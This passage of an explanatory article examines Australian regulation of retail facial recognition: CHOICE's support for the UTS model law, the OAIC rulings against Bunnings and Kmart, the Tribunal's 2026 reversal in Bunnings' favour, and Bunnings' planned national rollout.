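Someone could consistently agree with both polls, wanting a shop to recognise a man who had pulled a knife on a cashier and also wanting rules about how it does so. Neither set of published results shows whether people would accept a scan of their own face on every visit for that purpose, or whether they think a regulator should approve the system first. Those answers would be far more useful than the published results to anyone deciding whether to pass the model law.

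Davis and colleagues commissioned more detailed research, with 42 people in six online focus groups. Participants tried simulations of facial recognition at an office door, in a home loan application, at an airport and in police monitoring of a public space. Many wanted the law to require notice and consent before anyone used the technology on them. None of the simulations involved a shop, so this research does not show how people would weigh their privacy against the safety of retail workers.

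### CHOICE's ties to the proposal

CHOICE's investigation and Bower's input helped to shape the model law, and Davis and colleagues also thanked Alan Kirkland, then CHOICE's chief executive. This involvement was not improper, but people are likely to approve of a proposal they helped with, so CHOICE's endorsement is weaker evidence that the proposal is sound than an outsider's would be.

The same goes for some of its other supporters. The model law team's article for the University of Technology Sydney cited the backing of CHOICE and the Technology Council of Australia as a sign that civil society and industry agreed on the need for reform. Kate Pounder, the council's chief executive, is on the team's list of expert advisers. So is Kieran Pender of the Human Rights Law Centre, which publicly welcomed the proposed limits on police.

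Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome. It had donated to UTS, and one of its public policy directors, Owen Larter, was among the advisers. Microsoft had already restricted its sales of facial recognition. The UTS report says that less scrupulous companies gained market share when big firms pulled back. A law that bound every company would reduce that disadvantage, but it would also limit what Microsoft could sell in Australia, and there is no evidence that the donation influenced the text.

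### What CHOICE has asked for since

CHOICE was still promoting the UTS model law in March 2023. In its submission to the Privacy Act review, it said it "strongly supports" the model law and recommended that the government legislate it.

CHOICE's later statements are vaguer. When Kind's ruling against Bunnings came out in November 2024, Rafi Alam, a senior campaigns and policy adviser, said CHOICE was "continuing to call for a specific, fit-for-purpose law". CHOICE linked to its petition again but didn't mention the model law or UTS. Alam may well have had the model law in mind, since Bower had used the same phrase when she endorsed it in 2022.

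After the Kmart ruling in September 2025, Blakkarly asked for "stronger, fit-for-purpose laws" and clear regulation of facial recognition. A revised Privacy Act could satisfy both requests. His report on the ruling, *Kmart's facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*, does not mention the model law either. The report notes that the OAIC sought no financial penalty against Kmart or Bunnings, which may be why CHOICE had begun to complain that privacy law was hard to enforce as well as confusing.

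The September 2025 statement appears to be CHOICE's most recent public call for legislation. CHOICE has not withdrawn its endorsement of the model law, but seems to have stopped campaigning for it by name after March 2023.

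## What existing privacy law has allowed since 2022

While the model law remained a proposal, the OAIC continued to investigate Bunnings and Kmart under the Privacy Act. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against both retailers. Bunnings has since had the most important part of the ruling against it overturned, and in December 2026 it announced it would bring back facial recognition.

### Kind's ruling against Bunnings

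Kind made her determination in October 2024 and published it that November. It covered the 2018–2021 trial in 62 stores (63 by Bunnings' count) in New South Wales and Victoria. She found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent, probably from hundreds of thousands of people, and that no exception applied. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* (2026), she thought the technology's limitations meant Bunnings could never have reasonably believed it was necessary. She also faulted Bunnings' notices, privacy policies and governance of the system.

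Bunnings applied to the Administrative Review Tribunal on 25 November 2024. The Tribunal can reconsider the facts and replace a regulator's decision with its own. It heard the case over four days in October 2025, according to the OAIC, and ruled on 4 February 2026.

Bunnings and CHOICE had disagreed since 2022 about whether Bunnings collected anything from ordinary customers, and the Tribunal found that it did. According to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, the Tribunal found that holding a customer's image and biometric template in a server's working memory for about four milliseconds counted as collection. It also found that both were sensitive information, the image because Bunnings captured it for biometric identification. Bunnings therefore needed either consent from everyone who walked in or an exception.

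### Why Bunnings did not need consent

Bunnings relied on both of the permitted general situations that can apply to a shop, unlawful activity and serious threats to safety. The exception for serious threats also requires that getting consent be unreasonable or impracticable.

The two sides agreed that Bunnings faced serious threats and could not practicably ask every customer for consent. They disputed whether it reasonably believed, as both exceptions require, that it had to scan everyone. The belief must be honest and one that a reasonable person would hold on the facts. The Tribunal tested it by looking at how suitable the technology was, what alternatives existed and whether the intrusion was proportionate.

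On suitability, the Tribunal accepted that the system worked. Staff who received an alert could remove a known offender before anything happened, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting people after they had stolen or made threats. The system could recognise only a small share of all offenders, but the Tribunal thought it was enough that the system prevented some serious incidents and made staff feel safer. It was also satisfied that having a person check each match adequately addressed the risk of acting on a false one.

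The alternatives were harder to assess. The Tribunal considered that the stores are large, have several entrances and stock possible weapons, and that customers can drive into some stores. Security experts told the Tribunal that no other measure would consistently identify repeat offenders in that setting, and the Tribunal agreed.

That conclusion depends a lot on how one defines the problem. Facial recognition will beat almost anything else at recognising banned people among thousands of customers, but if the aim is to have fewer injured staff, then guards, gates and court orders against known offenders are serious alternatives. The OAIC has since tried to stop retailers from ruling out alternatives by defining the problem narrowly. In its July 2026 guide for retailers, it advises that an alternative does not have to be equally effective. A retailer has to consider whether less intrusive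 methods could practically and effectively help to achieve the same outcome.

On proportionality, the Tribunal weighed organised theft and serious abuse by repeat offenders against the effect on everyone else's privacy. It gave weight to the system's design, because the system deleted unmatched faces within milliseconds, was unlikely to suffer a cyber attack, and produced templates that nobody could use to reconstruct a face. The Tribunal concluded that the danger in the stores justified the intrusion.

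LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* notes that the Tribunal kept Kind's framework but disagreed with her on the facts. Other retailers will therefore face the same three tests.

### What Bunnings still got wrong

The Tribunal upheld Kind's other findings. Bunnings had used two entrance notices and a privacy poster, whose wording ranged from "video surveillance" to a statement that this "may include facial recognition". The Tribunal found them all inadequate. The privacy policies it examined mentioned images from cameras but not facial recognition. Bunnings argued that saying more would have tipped off offenders, but the Tribunal replied that a warning might have deterred them.

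Bunnings had taken legal advice, trained staff and restricted access to the system, but the Tribunal held that it should also have carried out a formal written privacy assessment. After this decision, a retailer that scans faces without such an assessment will probably breach its general duty to have proper procedures.

Either side could have appealed to the Federal Court. Kind announced on 5 March 2026 that she would not (MLex, *Australian tribunal's Bunnings ruling won't be appealed, privacy watchdog says*, 2026). The OAIC now treats the matter as finished.

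### Kmart and refund fraud

Kind ruled against Kmart in August 2025, before the Tribunal had heard the Bunnings case. Kmart had started trialling facial recognition in June 2020 and argued that it could scan customers without consent because refund fraud is unlawful activity.

Kind rejected this. According to Capital Brief's *Kmart's use of facial recognition tech was unlawful*, she found that Kmart had less intrusive ways to deal with the problem and that the system was of "limited utility". She considered it disproportionate to collect the faces of many thousands of people not suspected of fraud. Her determination ordered Kmart to publish a statement and eventually destroy the personal information it covered.

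Kmart defended the trial in a statement reported by The New Daily (2025), saying it had retained images only if they matched someone it knew or reasonably suspected had committed refund fraud. That is hard to reconcile with Kind's description of a database holding the faces of everyone who had entered the store, unless Kmart meant images kept after the database's time limit.

The Tribunal is reviewing this ruling too, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Kmart has a weaker case than Bunnings because refund fraud does not usually put anyone in danger, and it happens at a counter where an employee can ask for a receipt. Kmart also kept ordinary customers' face data for much longer than Bunnings did.

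Kmart's one useful point is that Bunnings' watchlist also included people suspected of refund fraud. The Tribunal accepted that system as a whole, so Kmart can argue that refund fraud is serious enough to count. But Bunnings could also point to violence, and the Tribunal has yet to decide whether a shop can scan everyone because of fraud alone.

### New guidance and the supermarket trials

The OAIC rewrote its guidance for retailers in July 2026 to reflect the Bunnings decision. It has warned that the decision is no "green light", and in the guide it asks retailers to consider each store's particular dangers. One assessment can cover several stores only if they are substantially similar, and a retailer should consider whether it could scan faces in just part of a store.

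The OAIC also advises that scanning everyone would be disproportionate to address less serious conduct that involves neither violence nor repeated offending. Signs must state specifically that facial recognition is in use and what it is for. The OAIC "strongly recommends" that businesses publish their privacy assessments, but they don't have to.

A business that takes bookings or signs up members can still ask people for consent before they arrive. A shop that anyone can walk into usually can't, so it has to rely on an exception to the consent requirement.

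Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two biggest supermarket chains, have been testing facial recognition, as bay 93.9's *Smile! Coles & Woolies Are Testing Facial Recognition* (2026) reported in August. In July 2022, both told CHOICE they had no plans to use it in their stores. Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) described warnings about mistaken identity and the gradual spread of mass surveillance. Bunnings' defence would not automatically cover the supermarkets. They may have as much trouble with violent customers, but people do not drive through their aisles, and few of their products are obvious weapons. People also have to buy food more often than timber, so the cameras would be harder to avoid.

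In the OAIC's surveys, the share of Australians who regard facial recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks they face rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026.

### Bunnings brings the cameras back

Bunnings announced on 1 December 2026 that it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian stores. The rollout starts in South Australia in February 2027, followed by Victoria from the middle of the year and then the other states and territories. The OAIC told Information Age that Bunnings had informed the regulator of the plan but that the regulator had not endorsed or approved it.

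The new system differs slightly from the one the Tribunal considered. Bunnings promises to delete unmatched faces within two seconds, whereas the old system took a few milliseconds. Two seconds is still very short, and it may be an upper limit rather than a typical time. But the Tribunal relied on rapid deletion when it found the trial proportionate, and that trial covered 62 stores in two states. If someone challenged the new system, Bunnings would have to justify it on its own facts.

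Bunnings' main justification is the safety of its staff. It recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26. According to its website, it already spends more than $10 million a year on security, and its measures include guards, body-worn cameras and licence plate recognition. It has finished installing facial recognition in all its New Zealand stores, where 69% of team members said the technology had improved safety, according to a July 2026 Bunnings media release. Comparing incidents before and after installation would be better evidence of improved safety than these responses, though staff are well placed to judge whether they feel safer.

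A watchlist can catch only people who are already on it, so the most useful figure for judging the Australian plan is the share of incidents that repeat offenders cause. Bunnings says they caused 28% of violent or aggressive incidents between July 2021 and June 2026, the Kyabram Free Press reported. In 2024 Bunnings put the share at about 70%, but that figure may have covered a wider range of incidents.

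If the 28% held for 2025–26, repeat offenders were behind roughly 2,260 of that year's events. The system could not prevent all of these, because some repeat offenders would get past the cameras or act before staff could respond. But the true share could be higher than 28%, because the cameras were off for most of those five years and staff may not recognise a repeat offender without them.

Rita Matulionyte, who researches technology law at Macquarie University, pointed out that the system would leave the "vast majority of incidents" untouched. Lauren Perry, who co-wrote the model law, called it disproportionate to scan millions of people because of a handful on a watchlist. The Tribunal had heard a similar objection to the trial and decided that a system can be worth having even if it catches only a minority of offenders. Neither position is unreasonable. They differ over how to weigh an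 assault on a shop worker against a brief, mostly harmless intrusion on a very large number of people, and more data about the cameras would resolve only part of that disagreement.

Critics also worry about mistakes. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia warned that false matches could lead security staff or the authorities to approach innocent shoppers. Human checks should catch many false matches, but they do not help someone a store has wrongly put on the watchlist. Matulionyte noted that in a dispute it is often unclear who the offender is. Entries last 24 months if the person does not offend again. Someone who learns of an entry can ask Bunnings to correct it, and the OAIC's guide gives businesses 30 days to respond in most cases.

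The other fear is that Bunnings will use the cameras for other purposes once it has paid for them. Bunnings says it will use facial recognition only for safety and to reduce crime and theft. The Tribunal approved only a limited purpose of that kind, so Bunnings would need a separate legal basis to track customers for marketing, which in practice would almost certainly be consent.

### The same cameras under the model law

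The Privacy Act and the model law both require the retailer to justify its cameras, but they differ on when it must do so and who can see the reasons. The table shows how each applies to Bunnings' watchlist, assuming the model law's high-risk rating stands.

| | Privacy Act | Model law |
|---|---|---|
| Who justifies the use | Bunnings | Bunnings |
| When | It needs a reasonable belief beforehand, but defends it only if challenged | Before it switches the system on |
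| To whom | The Privacy Commissioner, then the Tribunal | The regulator, probably the OAIC |
| Customers' consent | Not needed if a permitted general situation applies | Apparently needed, unless the regulator can waive the rule |
| What the public sees | Signs and a privacy policy | Notices and the full impact assessment on a public register |

The Tribunal's decision came more than seven years after the first scan at Bunnings, so even if it had agreed with Kind, it would have come too late to spare any of the customers who had been scanned. Under the model law, Bunnings and its staff would have gone without the system while the regulator considered it.

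The model law would have dealt most clearly with the failings that Kind and the Tribunal agreed on. Bunnings would have needed a public written assessment before it started using facial recognition. Its vague signs would also have been easier to challenge with a public document describing exactly what the cameras did.

It is much less clear whether Bunnings would have got permission. Kind would presumably have refused it, given her view of the facts in 2024. But Bunnings satisfied the Tribunal on questions much like those in the model law's proportionality test. A regulator that followed the Tribunal's reasoning might therefore authorise the system with conditions, such as limiting the watchlist to violent offenders or requiring Bunnings to publish its false matches, although the consent rules could still prevent this.

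Much would also depend on who could overrule the regulator. Bunnings won because the Tribunal could reconsider the facts. The model law allows challenges to the regulator's decisions on complaints only for errors of law. If the same limit applied to authorisations, a retailer that disagreed with the regulator about the danger in its stores might be unable to challenge that assessment.

### What the government did with the proposal

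In 2023, after the Privacy Act review, the federal government committed to new protections for facial recognition and to a general test of whether a business's use of personal information is fair and reasonable. LSJ reported in 2026 that the government had implemented neither.

Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024. Among other changes, businesses must disclose more in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026 if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. A watchlist that leads staff to turn customers away could well qualify. This change requires businesses to explain such a system, but not to get anyone's permission to run it.

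The Attorney-General's Department is responsible for the next round of reform, Tranche 2. Nobody appears to have introduced a federal bill based on the model law, and the OAIC's July 2026 guide still applies the general rules of the Privacy Act to shops.

Governments can legislate on facial recognition when they want to, as South Australia has. It requires venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use the technology to keep out people barred from gambling. The model law would instead restrict the technology, and would do so almost everywhere rather than in one industry.

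Retailers have also wanted reform, but of the opposite kind. In July 2025, while its case was before the Tribunal, Bunnings urged the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, to support changes to privacy law that would let shops use facial recognition against theft and violence. Bunnings won its case in February 2026 and got much of what it had asked for without a change to the law, so it now has less reason to press for one.
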